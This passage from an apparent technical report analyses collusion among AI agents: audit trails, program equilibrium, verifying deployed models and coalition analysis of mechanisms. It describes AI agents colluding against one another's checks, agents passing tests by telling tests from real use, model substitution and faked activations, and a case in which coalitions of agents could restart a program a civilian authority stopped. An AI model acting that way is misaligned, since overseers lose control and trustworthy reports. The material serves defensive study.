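If G equals L and δ is 0.9 per month, the cartel holds together when rivals discover the discounts within six months, but not when they take seven. Publishing actual prices shortens the delay.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes a case in which publishing prices seems to have raised them. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that 18 plants actually charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped that builders would shop around and push prices down. Instead, average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

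The clearest evidence comes from the area around Aarhus, Denmark. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994, and between April and July prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent. The four plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30 per cent, but by the end of the period they differed by only 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

Construction was recovering, but the concrete industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 it had produced over 50 per cent more concrete than in 1994 while using an estimated 41 per cent of its capacity. Wages hardly moved and cement became cheaper. Concrete prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half of the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions without publication, and they inferred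 the coordination from the pattern of prices. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

The competition authority collected actual invoice prices itself, which gave the firms figures they could trust. If the firms had tried to exchange prices through their trade association, any firm giving secret discounts would have had a reason to lie about them, and the authority would probably have objected. Colluding agents with a tamper-proof audit trail could likewise rely on its records instead of one another's word.

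Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that concluded American rail freight rates rose after Congress made the railways disclose their contracts. Ali and Liu's model showed that public wages can similarly help employers hold pay down. But disclosure doesn't always favour sellers. In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) say researchers disagree, with some arguing that better information helps firms plan and benefits buyers. Baltaji and Varshney cite work by Shi and colleagues in which AI agents colluded less when they could see less of their past interactions.

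### Group labels

Disclosure can weaken cooperation even when no agent gains from breaking a rule. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of language models, that had to reach a joint decision. In one game they chose a leader, and in the other they repeatedly chose a member to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. Success depended on the whole group, and no agent earned anything by favouring its own family.

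The researchers varied whether agents saw labels naming one another's model family. They looked for clusters of agents that followed one another's votes and scored how closely the clusters matched the labels. The score is near 0 if clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. When agents saw no labels, the researchers compared the clusters with the agents' true families instead.

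| Labels shown to the agents | Choosing a leader | Choosing whom to remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True model families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The agents formed factions around whatever label they saw, including colour names. On average, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent and led the agents to generate 55 per cent more text. When choosing a leader, labelled groups of nine succeeded 4 per cent less often than unlabelled ones, and labelled groups of 25 succeeded 15 per cent less often. The tested models were fairly small, so larger ones may react differently.

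Agents could tell individuals apart and vote for them by name even without group labels. The harm came from those labels, which an audit trail does not need in order to hold an individual to account.

### Long memories

A record also makes it easier to hold a grudge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven language models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, with a 0.99 probability of another round. Two or three copies of a model played together, and the researchers varied how many past rounds they could see. In a three-player public goods game, the average cooperation rates included:

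| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4% | 83% | 71% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models needed some history to cooperate, but cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. It stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten.

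To test whether the length of the history or its content had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in one game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Old defections in the record therefore seem to have kept conflicts going. Cooperation often fell further when the models reasoned before each decision. In the worst case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds when it answered directly and in 7 per cent when it reasoned first.

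Training can reduce the problem. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation rate in the public goods game with 80 visible rounds rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. But 98 per cent of the examples that passed their filter for this kind of reasoning ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happens, which would make it easy to exploit.

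### Known payoffs

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents should know about what a deal is worth to others. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each named a price for one unit of a good. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, until a bid was below the asking price. Agents with coarse information knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while agents with full information knew the exact figures.

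Full information reduced the share of possible gains achieved by Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent, and by Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. With every model, sellers asked for more above their costs, and with nearly every model, buyers offered less. Suppose a good costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the seller asks 85 and the buyer offers 55, they make no deal, although any price between 40 and 100 would have benefited both.

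The effect differed in other settings. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds of goods, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

These agents broke no rules, and the experiments disclosed valuations rather than actions. But an audit trail can reveal valuations indirectly, since anyone who reads it can estimate from an agent's past bids how much it is willing to pay.

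### What to show, to whom and when

A group can keep a complete record without showing all of it to every agent. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents but keeping them available to the program that coordinates the group, for assigning work and auditing. An auditor could still check whether four witnesses were copies of one model. Erdogan and colleagues found something similar for payoffs. A mediator that knew both agents' exact values proposed nearly ideal exchanges, but agents who negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information.

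Both solutions give more power to whoever sees everything. In the bribery games that was the leader, whom members paid. Hiding a leader's decisions would also hide any favouritism. In the human experiment, full disclosure did better than partial disclosure in all four settings, so disclosing less is not necessarily safer. Baltaji and Varshney also cite a study of AI research agents by Paglieri and colleagues, in which visible channels helped cheating spread but also let honest agents detect fraud and organise against it.

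Hashes can reduce how much agents have to trust the auditor. An agent could publish a hash of each entry combined with a random number, and show the entry and the number only to the auditor. If the hash didn't include the random number, competitors could guess a price by hashing every plausible price until one matched. In a dispute, the agent or the auditor could reveal the entry and the number, and everyone could check them against the hash. This would expose a false entry but not an auditor that ignores a breach, though having several independent auditors would make that less likely.

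Delaying disclosure is another way to separate the two uses of a record. An enforcer could see prices at once, while competing sellers see them only later. In the cartel example above, a seven-month delay would be long enough to break the cartel if its members had no faster source. Danish concrete prices rose even though the authority typically published them three months late. A longer delay would have made the figures less useful to the cartel, but also less useful to builders looking for low prices.

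Agents could also see only the last few rounds of the record while the enforcer keeps the full history. That might stop old conflicts from continuing, but an agent that broke a rule could then wait until the others can no longer see the breach. The enforcer would have to deal with the breach before then, or keep any outstanding penalty in the part of the record that agents see.

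## When agents can read one another's programs

An audit trail shows what agents have done. Agents that are programs could also show one another how they decide, before any of them acts. Agents could then refuse to deal with one that would cheat, so cooperation would be possible even among agents that meet only once.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalizes this idea as a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the text of all the others and outputs an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

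### Programs that compare their text

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against it faces defection and earns at most 1. Cooperation here doesn't require future interaction, a record of past actions or an enforcer.

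The same idea works for any number of players. Each copy of the program contains a list of penalties, and if one player's text differs, all the others impose the penalty for that player. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any outcome that the players can reach by acting independently and that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Folk theorems for repeated games establish a similar result but assume that players are patient.

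But these equilibria are brittle. An extra space makes two programs differ, and so does stating the same rule in a different order, as in "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Even if such differences are rare, a large enough group will probably contain one, just as rare accidents were enough to keep the public light red. Owners can avoid this by agreeing on one file in advance, but that is harder if they write their agents separately and update them at different times.

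A program can instead look for a proof about the other program's behaviour. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, describes a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, in which the program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against a copy of itself, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is easy, and extra spaces in the code do not affect it. Proofs about large programs are much harder to find.

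### Running the other program

A program could also run its opponent's program and copy what it does. If both players submit such a program, however, each run starts another and neither ever produces an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies the opponent's action.

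Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player A's program has a 95 per cent chance of running B's program. That run has a 95 per cent chance of running A's program again, and so on. The average chain contains (1 − ε)/ε = 19 runs, and only 0.6 per cent of chains contain 100 or more. Eventually one run cooperates without running the other program. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so A's program cooperates too. B's program does the same, so both players always cooperate.

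A player who submits a program that always defects earns 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average instead of 3. A program that defects only rarely is harder to deter. Each defection gains 2, but it also raises the other player's chance of defecting by 1 − ε as much, and a defection by the other player costs 3. Cheating therefore does not pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or **ε ≤ 1/3.**

The probability of looking, 1 − ε, has the same role as the discount factor δ in a repeated game. The program resembles "tit for tat", the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last action.

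This program responds to its opponent's behavior rather than the text of its opponent's code, so owners don't need to write identical code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it also cooperates with programs that search for proofs.

### Why three players are harder

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to run both of the others. If each program acts without running the others with probability ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9 new runs, so the tenth level has more than 600 on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half, or about 5 per cent here. With a thousand players, each program would have to act without running the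 others at least 99.9 per cent of the time to be sure of finishing.

In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each running just one other program, chosen at random. In a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, for example, each program can contribute with probability ε and otherwise copy a random other player. Cooper and colleagues analyse an equivalent game and find that this is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. With a thousand players and the same multiplier, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.0005, because a chain of random choices takes many steps to reach a single free-rider. At that limit, the average chain contains about 2,000 runs.

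Copying a random player works there because everyone can punish by stopping their own contributions, without knowing who stopped first. It fails when the punishment has to target the culprit. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on payoffs, or fine either of them 3 and give the money to the other. If everyone cooperates, each earns 6.

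Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect. Player 2 may be cheating, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection in a run that player 1 has not seen. Player 1 therefore does not know whom to fine.

### How shared random numbers help

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without running any programs. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including its own, on shortened versions of the list and uses the results as a history of play.

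Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. In step 1, every program receives the shortest version of the list, which begins with 0.04, and acts without looking because 0.04 is below ε. In step 2, the programs receive the version that begins with 0.35 and see what happened in step 1. In step 3, the only step that counts, they receive the full list. The process must end because all the runs stop at the same number.

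In the game with fines, let player 1 fine whoever defected first, and let players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. Player 2 then replaces its program with one that always defects:

| Step | List begins | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.04 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | 11 |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.35 | fines player 2 | defects | defects | 5 |
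| 3 (real) | 0.62 | fines player 2 | defects | defects | 5 |

Everyone sees the same history, so player 1 knows that player 2 defected first. For player 2, the real step is the first with probability 0.1 and a later one with probability 0.9. Defecting therefore earns player 2 an average of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.6, less than the 6 from cooperating. The threat works whenever ε is at most 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. If ε is small enough, some equilibrium produces a given combination of payoffs, provided that the players can reach it, possibly by coordinating on a random signal, and that it gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it by acting independently. The theorem requires every program to receive the same random sequence and use the same ε. Programs must also be able to detect when another program uses private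 random numbers, so that they can punish it.

The numbers must also stay unknown until everyone has submitted a program. A player who knew that the real list begins with 0.62 could write a program that defects only when given that list, and the others would never see it defect in a simulation.

### What is lost without them

If each program has only its own random numbers, the players can still cooperate in the game with fines, because each player's action independently adds to or subtracts from the others' payoffs. Cooper and colleagues use a three-pirate game to show what can go wrong when punishment requires joint action.

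The pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A single defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone ends with 9, but if only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector.

With shared numbers, pirates 2 and 3 see a defection in the same simulated step and both hire the lawyer. A pirate who always defects then gets 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise, so defecting brings no expected gain if ε is at most 1/5.

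Without shared random numbers, pirate 1 can write a program that defects with probability 3/4 and makes the same choice at every step of a given simulation. The other two pirates simulate it with different random numbers, so their results are independent of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Each hires a lawyer three quarters of the time, but both hire one only 56 per cent of the time. Pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still earns 10.66.

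Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers. Full cooperation is possible without those numbers if the programs compare their text, because a single difference reveals to all of them at the same time which program deviated.

Filan objects that there are many public sources of random numbers, and that agents might not agree on which to use. Oesterheld replies that programs still finish if they choose slightly different values of ε, though the theorem no longer applies exactly. If the programs use different sources, they are in the same situation as the pirates without shared numbers. A platform that already keeps the agents' shared state could publish one random sequence for all of them.

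### The cost of simulating many agents

Even with shared random numbers, programs that repeat every simulation would take infinitely long on average when ε is small. Most of those simulations are duplicates, so each program can store its results and reuse them. Cooper and colleagues show that each program then needs to run each of the N programs only once per step, and the average running time is finite.

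In the public goods game with a thousand players and a multiplier of 1.5, ε can be as high as 1/3. An agent then simulates two earlier steps on average, or about 2,000 runs. Programs that each copy one random player need about as many runs, but here the runs within a step can be done in parallel. If all thousand agents simulate separately, one joint decision takes about two million runs, which is expensive if each run calls a language model.

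A platform could run the simulations once for everyone, but the agents would then have to trust it. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a program could first check whether its opponent follows the same scheme and, if so, work out the result without running a simulation. This would save the most computation when most agents are honest and use well-known programs.

### Is the disclosed program the one running?

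All these results assume that the program an agent discloses is the one that chooses its action. Suppose instead that each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that players who do not randomise over programs can then sustain only the outcomes they could sustain without randomising in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

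Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having one computer run all the programs. A shared platform can do the same for short programs, such as automatic contracts. An agent built on a language model more often runs on its owner's server or a hosting company's. Its owner can publish a hash of the program, which others can use to check that the disclosed text has not changed, but not that the server is running it.

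Substitution already seems to happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which 11 produced outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's original model. The paper proposes a cheap test that asks a model many times for a random number between 1 and 100 and compares the distribution of answers with the original's. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. Duclaux and colleagues add that an agent can pass any test and still cheat if it can distinguish tests from real interactions.

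A verifier with a copy of the model can also repeat the computation but, as with PeerReview, the outputs may differ even if everyone is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, although the model was set to choose the most likely word each time. Some methods therefore compare the model's internal values (activations) and allow for small numerical differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could still write any text it likes, run the model on that text afterwards and submit the matching activations.

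Two methods aim to provide stronger evidence. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of the activations, and the client recomputes selected parts of the model inside secure hardware. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model.

Verifying the model is still not enough, because an agent's behavior also depends on its prompt, memory and tools, and its owner might override its decision. One remedy is for the platform to accept only actions signed with a key that never leaves the secure hardware running the whole disclosed agent. The other agents then have to trust the maker of that hardware.

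### Can agents read a neural network?

Proofs about behaviour are currently practical only for small programs. Duclaux and colleagues used a proof checker to verify how programs of a few lines each would play against one another. This took about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by AI agents, and some outcomes still depend on an open problem in logic. A neural network with billions of parameters is far beyond this method.

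An agent can simulate another by running its network, even without understanding how it works. But this requires access to the network, which its owner may want to keep secret, and the simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is being simulated. Seeing yesterday's account balances, for example, could reveal this.

A third approach is to have language models read and interpret the programs, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested a version with nine strategies written in plain English and applied by Claude Opus 4.6. In each encounter, one player read the other's strategy, then either split a sum equally or kept it all. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last, receiving a share only from the strategy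 that always shared.

The rules favoured this result. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so it gave up little by sharing conditionally. The same model also interpreted and carried out every strategy, so no player could write one thing and do another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that when language models write the programs themselves, some of the strategies are deceptive.

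Glass notes that a language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is worded, but that it sometimes misreads one. In a large group, such misreadings would penalise honest agents, as an auditor's false alarms do.

When agents can read one another's programs better, they can also collude more easily. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with small programs, agents cooperated more when they could learn more about one another. The researchers consider this dangerous because cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. They suggest controlling how much such agents can learn about one another. An overseer could still inspect the programs, just as an auditor can inspect the audit records that agents show to no one else.

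## Calculating whether a mechanism holds

Before running any agents, an analyst who knows a mechanism's rules can calculate who would gain by breaking them. The analyst starts with a group in which everyone complies, then calculates the most that one agent could gain by changing its behaviour, the most that two could gain together, and so on up to the whole group. The results show the size of the smallest coalition that profits from a breach. The analyst then repeats the calculation for groups with more agents.

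### Writing down the game

The analyst first lists the players, their actions, the signals they receive, who can read the record, the sanctions, and the side payments agents could make.

The players in the game may be the agents' owners rather than the agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, analyse a game in which each owner chooses which agent to deploy. In one example, two owners bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can add a market-price tool. In equilibrium both use the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23.

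*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers populations in which a few language models guide many players, so the game is really between the models. If one model guides ten agents in a group of fifty, the analyst should treat those ten as a coalition from the start.

A promised side payment can change what agents' owners do without ever being paid. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners choose a message format for their agents. They earn 5 and 3 if both choose format L, 3 and 5 if both choose S, and −2 each if they differ. Suppose a third party promises the first owner 6 for choosing L while the other chooses S. The first owner then does better with L whatever the second chooses, so the second chooses L too. The third party therefore pays nothing, and a record of payments would not show the promise.

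### An audited public goods game

In a one-round game, each of N agents receives 10 units, and the rule is to contribute all of them to a pool, which is then multiplied by 1.5.

| Part of the game | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Players | N agents with separate owners |
| Actions | Contribute 10 units or keep them; as an inspector, report a shortfall or stay silent |
| Signals | Inspectors see an audited agent's contribution without error |
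| Record access | For each audit, the platform draws two other agents at random as inspectors, and only they see the entry |
| Sanction | A fine of 25 if both inspectors report a shortfall; the money leaves the game |
| Side payments | Coalition members can share their gains as they like |

Requiring two reports protects agents against a single false accuser. Agents outside the coalition always report truthfully, and coalition members never report one another.

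Take a coalition of k agents. A member that keeps its 10 units lowers every agent's return by 15/N, which costs the coalition 15k/N in total. If the platform audits that member, it pays the fine only if both inspectors are outsiders. With q as the probability of an audit, the coalition's expected gain from each member that keeps its money is

**10 − 15k/N − 25q × (N − k)(N − k − 1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)).**

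This amount is the same for every member that keeps its money, so the coalition does best if all k members keep their money when the amount is positive and if all comply when it is negative. The table gives the gain per member when all k keep their money. Two audits per round cover 40 per cent of a group of five but only 4 per cent of a group of fifty, where covering 40 per cent takes twenty audits.

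| Coalition size | 5 agents, 2 audits | 50 agents, 20 audits | 50 agents, 2 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | −0.30 | +8.70 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.19 | +8.44 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.09 | +8.18 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −0.001 | +7.92 |
| 5 | −5.00 | +0.08 | +7.66 |
| 15 | – | +0.44 | +4.99 |
| 25 | – | −0.05 | +2.24 |
| 50 | – | −5.00 | −5.00 |

With five agents, no coalition can profit by breaking the rule. With fifty agents and the same audit rate, no single agent can profit, but any coalition of 5 to 24 agents can. If the total number of audits stays the same instead of the rate, each of the fifty agents gains by breaking the rule alone.

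The coalition of five is also stable. Once the others have agreed to stay silent, a member earns 1.28 more by keeping its money than by contributing, and nobody earns anything by reporting.

With an audit rate of 40 per cent, the smallest profitable coalition has five members for any group size of 14 or more. Five agents are 10 per cent of a group of 50 but only 0.5 per cent of a group of 1,000, although each member would gain only 0.005 in the larger group.

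At the higher audit rate, a slightly larger fine also deters coalitions. Among fifty agents, a fine of 24.25 is enough to deter individuals, and about 27.3 is enough to deter every coalition. With only two audits, these fines rise to 242.50 and about 273. For the group of five, they are 17.50 and 20.

Requiring two inspectors to agree protects against false accusations, but it also makes collusion profitable in the group of fifty with twenty audits. If one report were enough, no coalition could profit there. Adding members would still raise the chance of getting a friendly inspector, but the coalition's lost returns would grow faster.

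*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, defines a mechanism as (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if no coalition of up to τ members can raise its total expected payoff by more than B. With fifty agents and twenty audits, the game is (4, 0)-resistant. It is also (50, 7)-resistant, because the most profitable coalition, which has 17 members, gains just under 7 in total. Both results hold only for the strategies that the analyst considered.

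### How the task grows

In the worked game, only the size of a coalition matters. If agents have different powers or payoffs, the analyst may have to examine every coalition separately. Twenty agents can form 1,350 coalitions of up to three members, and 100 agents can form 166,750. If each of the 100 agents has ten alternative strategies, those coalitions have about 162 million joint deviations. With no limit on coalition size, 20 agents can form about a million coalitions and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰.

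Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of coalitions to check. Fifty identical agents can form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, but these come in only 50 sizes. If the agents are split into two roles, with 25 in each, there are 675 combinations of members from each role to check.

Restricted communication also reduces the number of coalitions to check. If 100 agents sit in a ring and can coordinate only through their neighbours, there are only 300 connected coalitions of up to three members. But the analyst has to be sure that the agents have no other channel, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used.

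A third way to reduce the computation is to use the pattern of who affects whom. Liu and colleagues look for the outcome that gives coalitions the least to gain. They draw a graph that connects two players if both influence the same player's payoff. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. If each agent in a long line affects only itself and its neighbours, the treewidth is 2 however long the line is. In a public goods game everyone affects everyone, so the treewidth is N − 1 and the analyst has to rely on symmetry instead.

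In general, it is easy to verify that a given coalition profits, because anyone can add up its members' gains, but hard to show that no coalition does. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that checking whether a given equilibrium withstands all coalitions is co-NP-complete, so there is no known fast method that works for all such games, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists. Deciding whether a game has any such equilibrium is harder still, even if each player has at most three neighbours.

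Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, show that the check takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed, and that it must cover deviations in which a coalition randomises. Suppose two agents get 1 each. One joint deviation would give them 5 and 0, and another would give them 0 and 5. Neither deviation benefits both agents, but choosing between the two with equal probability gives each agent 2.5 on average.

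For small protocols, a program can do the whole proof. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes a complete game tree and the intended course of play. The tool either proves that no group can profit by deviating or identifies a group that can and shows how. On request, it also finds a condition on the payoffs that would make the protocol secure, if there is one. In a model of an auction, it found that the auctioneer could collude with a bidder and that no condition on the payoffs would make the auction secure.

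The largest protocol that Rain and colleagues analysed had five players and 36,113 nodes. The tool could not finish a full model of noughts and crosses within an hour, but it finished in 108 seconds after the researchers removed symmetrical branches. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) adds that such tools check protocols in isolation, although combining protocols can create new weaknesses.

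### What a coalition could reach

The analyst can also leave out payoffs and ask which coalitions can cause a given harm. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) do this in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* for five AI agents that run a computing centre. They suppose that a civilian authority has lawfully stopped a dangerous program, and ask which agents could restart it using only actions that their permissions allow.

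There are two basic ways to get around the stop order. In the first, the scheduler classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the order does not cover. The continuity controller, whose job is to restore critical services, then starts the copy. In the second, the planning agent classifies the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the issuing official as unauthorised, which voids the order. The continuity controller then restarts the original program.

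Sahoo and Shenk's minimal-coalition measure, κ, is the size of the smallest coalition that can reach the forbidden outcome. Here κ is 2, because the scheduler and the continuity controller can restart the program together, but no agent can do it alone from the normal starting state. A review that checks agents one at a time from that state therefore finds nothing wrong. Of the 31 possible coalitions, the 10 that contain at least one of the two basic teams can restart the program.

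Reviewing permissions one at a time fails in the same way. The agents' actions depend on four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. No single power makes a restart possible, but 7 of the 16 combinations do.

Checking agents one at a time can still reveal the problem if the check includes other starting states. Once the program is critical and either a standby copy or a flag exists, the continuity controller can restart it without help from other agents. But the reviewer has to think of those states in advance, whereas a search over coalitions shows how they arise. Old entries in the shared state can also reduce the number of agents needed. For example, if a flag remains from a routine audit, the second route needs two agents instead of three.

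Sahoo and Shenk propose controlling the restart, since both routes depend on it. Removing the restart permission works from every starting state they consider, but it also stops the controller from restoring legitimate services. Another option is a rule that whoever created the conditions for a restart may not request it. Under this rule, a breach requires more agents but is still possible.

They derived all these results by hand for one invented system, whose agents follow fixed rules and have no goals. The measure therefore shows what the permissions allow agents to do, not what they would gain by doing it. In the public goods game, any single agent can keep its money, so κ is 1, but with fifty agents and twenty audits the smallest coalition that profits has five members. Measuring reach is more useful when the analyst does not know what the agents want, because their motives do not matter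 if no coalition can reach the outcome.

An exact search must examine all 2ᴺ − 1 coalitions of N agents. For large systems, Sahoo and Shenk suggest starting with a group that causes the harm and removing members until no more can be removed without preventing it. The size of the remaining group is only an upper limit on κ, because a different, smaller coalition may also cause the harm.

### Estimating the game from simulations

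Many systems are too complicated for a payoff formula. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method that estimates payoffs by simulation. The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates combinations of them many times and averages the payoffs. They then solve the estimated game as if it were exact, and add new strategies to see whether the solution still holds.

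In one of their examples, three bidders take part in a series of auctions and can bid 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next item is worth to them. These strategies form 27 combinations, which symmetry reduces to ten. After 10,000 simulations of each, the estimated payoff was 51.5 if all three bid 30 per cent. A bidder who switched to 50 per cent would earn 44.2, and one who switched to 70 per cent would earn 28.9. Bidding 30 per cent is therefore an equilibrium among these strategies. In a later test, switching to 40 per cent gave 50.5, so bidding 30 per cent was still an equilibrium with that option added.

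Wellman and colleagues focus on deviations by one player, but an analyst can simulate coalitions in the same way. If fifty identical agents each have two ways to break a rule, coalitions of up to five agents have only 20 distinct combinations of breaches.

The analyst can invent the strategies or train agents to find them. Policy-space response oracles is a widely used training procedure that works in rounds. Each round estimates how the existing strategies pay off against each other, chooses a mix of them as the opponent, and trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mix. To look for collusion, the analyst can fix the behaviour of agents outside the coalition and reward each member with the coalition's total payoff. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, also allows for members that are only partly committed to the coalition's goal.

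A neural network trained this way may find a profitable breach that is hard for people to understand. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) instead has a language model write each new strategy as a program. An analyst can then read the program to see how the breach works and repair the mechanism.

### When the search finds nothing

A single profitable deviation refutes a claim that a mechanism is safe, but failing to find one does not prove the claim, because the search may have left out a profitable strategy. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game that has four strategies. If the analyst considers only the first strategy, then the first two, then the first three, each smaller game has a stable solution, but a player could gain 3, 4 and 5 respectively by switching to the fourth strategy. The missed gain grows as the search progresses and disappears only when the analyst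 adds the fourth strategy.

Random variation can hide a profitable deviation even when the search includes it. In the public goods game with fifty agents and twenty audits, an analyst can calculate directly from the formula that each member of a five-agent coalition gains 0.08 on average. Without the formula, the analyst would need about 84,000 independent observations for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, because a member's result in a single round depends mostly on whether it pays the fine of 25.

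Too few simulations can also make an unstable outcome look stable. The analyst can reduce the noise in the results by adjusting for known sources of random variation. In a simulated supply chain where each run took seven hours of computing time, adjusting for customer demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half.

A failed search is more informative if the analyst reports which coalitions and strategies it covered and the smallest gain it could have detected. The analyst can also test the search on a game with a known weakness, such as the coalition of five in the worked game. A search that misses that coalition may miss similar ones elsewhere.

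Even a complete proof covers only the game the analyst wrote down. In the worked game, an operator who secretly runs five of the fifty agents needs no one else's agreement to coordinate them. If the analyst had counted those agents as separate players and checked only single deviations, the mechanism would have looked safe.

### Agents that do not play the equilibrium

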